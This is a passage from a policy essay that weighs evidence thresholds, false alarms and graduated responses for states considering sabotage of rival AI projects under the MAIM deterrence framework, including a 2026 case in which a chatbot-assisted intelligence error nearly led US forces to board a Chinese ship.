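*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

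which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a needless attack would do 30 units of harm and a justified one would prevent 70 (*B*), the government should attack only if it is more than 30 percent sure that the attack is justified. If it comes to believe that the rival's success would mean total and permanent defeat, *B* might rise to 2,970. The threshold would then fall to 1 percent, even though the evidence about the project had not changed.

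It helps to separate the beliefs that go into *B*. Let *K* be what an attack costs whether or not it was justified, *L* the loss if a real threat goes ahead, and *s* the chance that the attack prevents that loss. Then *C* equals *K*, *B* equals *sL* − *K*, and the bar becomes:

*K* / (*sL*)

A strike that costs 100 and has a 50 percent chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 is worthwhile only if the government is at least 20 percent confident that the project would cause that loss. For a hacking operation that costs 1 and has a 5 percent chance of working, the threshold is 2 percent. Mueller similarly argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that defenses discourage an attacker only if attacking is expensive, because there is little reason not to try an attack that costs little, even if it will probably fail. A government is therefore more likely to sabotage a harmless project covertly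 than to bomb one.

The formula compares attacking now with never attacking. If the government can wait for more evidence without losing its chance to act, it should usually demand more certainty than the formula requires.

### One sign or two?

A hypothetical example shows how strong the evidence from an alarm is. Suppose 5 percent of projects like the rival's are real threats, so 2,000 projects would include 100 real threats and 1,900 harmless projects. The government watches for a sign that appears in 80 percent of real threats and 10 percent of harmless projects. The table compares three rules, two of which use a second, independent sign that is just as accurate.

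| What sets off the alarm | Real threats caught | Harmless projects flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one sign | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Both signs together | 64 | 19 | 77% |
| Either sign | 96 | 361 | 21% |

An alarm based on a single sign is wrong more than two-thirds of the time, because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. Requiring both signs makes an alarm far more reliable but misses 36 percent of real threats. Accepting either sign misses only 4 percent but flags almost one in five harmless projects.

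The best rule depends on how much the government fears losing. If it thinks losing would be twice as bad as launching an attack that is sure to work, it should attack only when the chance of a real threat is at least 50 percent, which requires an alarm from both signs. If losing would be five times as bad, the threshold is 20 percent, and one sign is enough. If losing would be twenty times as bad, the threshold is 5 percent. The government would then attack even if one sign appeared and the other did not, which leaves about a 9 percent chance of a real threat. Since it put the chance at 5 percent to begin with, it would be on the verge of attacking with no evidence.

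Governments also keep looking. If this one reviews a harmless project every three months for two years and the eight results are independent, the chance that the single sign misfires at least once is:

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57 percent

The figure is 81 percent if either sign is enough and 8 percent if the rule requires both. This affects deterrence as well as safety. A rival with a dangerous project would almost certainly set off any of these alarms within eight reviews. If the government acted on every alarm under the one-sign rule, an innocent rival would still face a 57 percent chance of being attacked, so restraint would give it only limited protection.

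Repeated reviews also reduce the share of threats that the stricter rule misses, from 36 percent after one review to 13 percent after two. However, a project that takes less than three months to become decisive might be reviewed once or never, so a government can safely use the stricter rule only for dangers that develop slowly.

The starting figure of 5 percent is a judgment, much of it about intent. If the government starts at 1 percent, as it might with an ally, the same single alarm raises the chance of a real threat to 7 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, the alarm raises the chance to 67 percent. Using intent this way is reasonable as long as reassuring evidence counts too. When the single sign is absent, the estimate should fall from 5 percent to about 1 percent. American analysts judging Iraq before 2003 instead took missing evidence as a sign of good concealment.

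Nobody knows the real error rates for AI projects, because no government has a record of past AI threats to calculate them from. The observability problems Arnold lists in AI Frontiers suggest that 80 and 10 percent may be optimistic.

### Signs that share a cause

The second sign raised the chance of a real threat to 77 percent only because its errors were independent of the first sign's errors. In practice, signs are often wrong for the same reason. Suppose a country buys 100,000 advanced chips for a national cloud service. Its data centers use more power, its builders add cooling equipment, and its security staff tighten access to protect the new hardware. An analyst could count these as three separate warnings, even though they all result from one innocent purchase.

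Suppose that when the first sign gives a false alarm, the second also does half the time instead of one time in ten. Both signs would then flag 95 harmless projects instead of 19, and the chance that a double alarm is real would fall from 77 to 40 percent. If the two signs always appeared together, the second would add no information and the chance would be 30 percent.

Adding more signs to the list doesn't prevent false alarms. RYAN, the Soviet program to watch for a NATO attack, gave officers in London twenty tasks. If each of twenty independent signs had a 10 percent chance of giving a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 88 percent.

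A government learns more from several signs if they have different innocent explanations. A chip purchase could explain a jump in power use, but it wouldn't explain a stolen test result showing that a model can do AI research alone. The evidence should also come from different sources, and different people should interpret it. Otherwise one unreliable spy or one faulty method could produce every sign.

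### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report circulated across the military and caused immediate alarm. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship.

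The report was wrong. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). Some details may be incomplete because CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

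Many people saw the report, but they were all relying on one assessment, so their agreement was little extra evidence that it was right. The circumstances also reduced the evidence needed to act. The United States was already at war in the region, nuclear weapons parts would have been a grave danger, and boarding one ship probably seemed a small risk compared with letting them through. Boarding a Chinese ship by mistake could still have caused a crisis with a nuclear-armed state.

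Agencies watching a foreign AI program would have strong reasons to use AI, since no human team could read every permit, job advertisement and intercepted message. But if they used the same model to interpret satellite images, test results and leaders' speeches, its errors could make all three kinds of evidence seem to agree. Officials caught the mistake about the ship in time, but fewer people might be able to catch a mistake that led to secret sabotage.

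### Would MAIM make false alarms more dangerous?

Critics at RAND raised this danger the month the MAIM paper appeared. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that states would find it very hard to know when a rival's AI had reached the critical point. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a later essay, Mazarr added that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

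The RAND critics also doubted that the threat would restrain anyone. A state that halted its AI program would lose roughly what it would lose in an attack. It might therefore prefer to continue, hoping to reach superintelligence in time to prevent the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply, as they do to Arnold, that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. A country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They think MAIM would replace this disorder with gradual escalation, talks about red lines, and inspections. They also reject calling the threat coercive, because they regard a bid for total dominance as the original aggression.

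Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is convincing about where the suspicion comes from. A president who believed that China was weeks from superintelligence would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had named the policy. They also point out that cyber forces prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even in quieter times.

A declared policy of sabotage could still make a mistake more likely. It would give agencies a reason to prepare more thoroughly, for example by setting up hidden access to a rival's data centers. Sabotage would then cost less and be more likely to work, so by the formula *K* / (*sL*), weaker evidence would justify it. Inspections could offset this effect, but they would have to be in place before the threats became most dangerous.

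Game theory gives each side some support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is the better choice for each player whatever the other does, so both sabotage. This fits the claim that the race itself produces the conflict. But when Root adds pre-emptive strikes to the model, the rivalry becomes less stable, as the RAND critics would expect. Root finds more room for cooperation, particularly on preventing the spread of dangerous AI, when the model includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries.

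*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries' earlier choice of whether to develop AI faster but less safely. Both tend to accelerate when the perceived advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks seem greater, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. The basic model assumes that both countries have the same information and perceptions, so it can't show what happens when one misjudges the other, which is the main danger with triggers.

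Two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress, and that a faster, more open race could be steadier. In the invented example, shortening the period from two years to six months cuts the single sign's chance of misfiring from 57 percent to 19 percent. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replies in effect that haste is also dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. A faster race would also give leaders less time to check each alarm.

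### How bad would losing be?

The threshold for an attack depends on how much a government expects to lose, and the political scientist James Fearon argues that many people exaggerate the potential loss. His essay in the same volume contends that AGI will not let one nuclear power conquer another. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need to destroy all its enemy's weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defense.

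Fearon considers a successful disarming strike and a nearly perfect missile shield both very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If it had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that all would work would be about 37 percent. The defender could also add decoys or move its submarines into a large lake. Against a nearly perfect missile shield, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country.

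Fearon uses North Korea to show what nuclear weapons can do. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its arsenal makes it very hard to invade. If a country that far behind can protect itself, the United States or China could probably survive coming second in AI. In the formula, *L* would then be a serious loss instead of total defeat, so a government would need much stronger evidence before attacking.

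The essay also considers what happens if people assume that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. No defense would then be adequate, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. This is the formula's extreme case, in which *L* grows without limit, the threshold for acting falls to zero, and evidence no longer affects the decision.

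Fearon's argument applies to conquest and coercion by a rival state. Nuclear weapons would not deter an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, and Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger. His essay therefore gives a government that mainly fears such an accident no reason to raise its threshold for acting against an AI project. Governments may also not believe his argument.

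Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, describes a dilemma raised by another RAND paper on preventive attack. If leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, explaining its power to them could make war more likely, but keeping them uninformed would leave them unprepared.

A RAND exercise called Two Moonshots shows how such beliefs can affect advice. Predd and colleagues ran it six times, with participants advising on a simulated crisis in two turns. In the first, intelligence reports indicated that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. This was evidence about intent and planned activity, but not about existing capability. In the second, a leading American company asked for government help after its system passed a performance threshold that the company claimed represented AGI.

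Participants had to judge whether China's schedule was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own system. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a lasting advantage. Those who expected such an advantage favored more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

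The participants responded to the same scenario but disagreed about what to do. Those who expected the greatest loss were also the most willing to skip procedures that might catch an error like the one about the Chinese ship. Six discussions of an invented crisis can't predict what a president would do, and people facing a real war might be more careful.

Mueller's essay looks at the problem from the other side and asks how a country could discourage attacks on its own AI projects. Each of his three approaches changes part of the attacker's calculation:

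- **Protection**, such as dispersed or hardened sites, lowers the attack's chance of success.
- **Threats of retaliation** raise its cost, provided the victim can identify the attacker.
- **Reassurance**, such as openness or sharing the technology, reduces what the attacker expects to lose by waiting.

Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage, because an attacker that expects to stay hidden doesn't expect to be punished. Reassurance matters most when a rival is desperate, as Japan was in 1941. Mueller also points out that China might not want to stop an American project at all. It could let the United States develop AGI first, then copy the results and try to use them better. In that case, sabotage would destroy research that China hoped to steal.

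### Questions, inspections, then disruption

A government has options between attacking and doing nothing. The formula sets a different threshold for each response, because a mistaken question to a foreign ministry does far less harm than a mistaken missile strike. A combined trigger could therefore call for stronger action as different kinds of evidence accumulate.

Suppose a government watches for three signs. The activity sign is a large, unexplained rise in computing at a rival's data centers. The capability sign is a test result suggesting that the rival's best model can do AI research alone. The intent sign is a leaked plan to use AI for dominance. If the signs are independent of one another and each is as accurate as the sign in the earlier example, the same 2,000 projects divide as follows.

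| Signs present | Real threats | Harmless projects | Chance of a real threat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,385 | Under 0.1% | Keep watching |
| One | 10 | 462 | 2% | Ask questions |
| Two | 38 | 51 | 43% | Demand an inspection |
| Three | 51 | 2 | 96% | Disrupt the project |

When only one sign is present, the chance of a real threat falls below the original 5 percent, because the other two are absent. That is far too low to justify sabotage but high enough to justify asking questions. Over eight independent reviews, a harmless project would have a 92 percent chance of being questioned at least once, about a 20 percent chance of facing at least one demand for inspection, and a less than 1 percent chance of being disrupted.

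If disruption required all three signs, a single review would miss 49 of the 100 real threats. But 48 of those 49 would still prompt questions or a demand for inspection, and the replies would provide more evidence. A cloud company, for example, might show that ordinary customers were using the extra chips. Sabotage reduces the available evidence, because a damaged project is likely to move somewhere harder to watch, as Iraq's nuclear program did after the attack on the Osirak reactor.

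These steps depend on how much evidence there is, whereas the steps on MAIM's escalation ladder mainly increase the harm to the project, starting with covert sabotage. A government could use both by ruling out even mild sabotage until it had asked for an explanation and an inspection. The United States and China could send these requests through the channel they announced in September 2026, if they agreed that a suspicious AI project counts as an incident.

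The combined trigger can be too slow. If questions take two weeks, talks about an inspection six, and the decision and sabotage eight, the whole process lasts 16 weeks, too long to stop a three-month breakout. The government could ask the rival to suspend automated research during the talks, but it might be unable to check that the rival had done so. Questioning the rival can also reveal what the government knows and help the rival find the spy who supplied the information.

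A rival would also try to hide the sign that was easiest to hide, usually intent. If secrecy meant that intent was visible in only 20 percent of real threats, all three signs would appear in about 13 percent of them. A friendly country with a reckless laboratory would never show hostile intent, so a rule requiring all three signs would also miss a loss of control there.

Intent therefore works better as a reason to be more or less suspicious than as a requirement. A government could consider disruption if it had strong evidence of both a dangerous capability and a dangerous activity, and the rival had refused a reasonable inspection. If the project belonged to an ally, the government could offer technical help first. Refusal is imperfect evidence, but it would mean the government had tried a safer way to resolve its doubts.

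The signs would also be less independent than assumed in the table. A rival's huge chip purchase could make analysts expect both a more capable model and more research activity. The 96 percent figure is therefore closer to a best case. A government could reduce the problem by having a separate team judge each sign before seeing the other teams' conclusions.

### Should the lines be precise?

A government with a combined trigger still has to decide how much of it to announce. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to shape a rival's sense of risk, and precise red lines as only one tool for this, alongside deliberate ambiguity and continuing talks. They compare ambiguous red lines to laws that require people to behave "reasonably", which restrain behavior without listing every offense. They consider tax law, which depends much more on exact rules, unusually fragile.

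Ambiguity makes it harder for a rival to stay just below a threshold. If a rival knows that the threshold is exactly 1,000 AI systems doing research without human direction, it can run 900 safely. If it knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 500 and 1,500, with every number equally likely, running 900 carries a 40 percent risk of having crossed it. A cautious rival would stay below 500.

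The comparison with law leaves out the courts. When two people disagree about what is reasonable, a judge can settle the matter, and earlier rulings help others predict the result. The United States and China have no judge to decide whether an AI project is reasonable. Hendrycks and Khoja's other example is the vague American threat of nuclear retaliation for a devastating cyberattack. A rival can easily stay well away from that line because ordinary business doesn't require taking down a power grid, but an AI company can stay well away from a vague limit on research only by giving up useful work.

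Hendrycks and Khoja expect talks to clarify vague lines over time. They suggest that if talks fail, an early and limited act of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far. For this to work, the rival would have to recognize the sabotage and know which of its activities provoked it, which may be unclear even after it discovers the attack. They also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on a victim knowing who attacked it. Anonymous sabotage might discourage AI development in general, but it can't clearly show where a particular state has drawn its line.

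Precise lines also have drawbacks for the state that announces them. Mueller notes that they can make a threat more credible, but that leaders dislike giving up flexibility, and that American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats in the past decade.

A graduated system can combine exact and less exact triggers. A government could say exactly what would lead it to ask questions or request an inspection, such as an undeclared training run above a certain size. Little would be lost if a rival stayed just below that limit, and a rival that crossed it by accident could explain. The government could be less exact about what would lead to sabotage. It might say that it would consider disruption if it found strong evidence of unsupervised AI research and the rival refused inspection, without promising to act or naming the number of AI systems it would tolerate.
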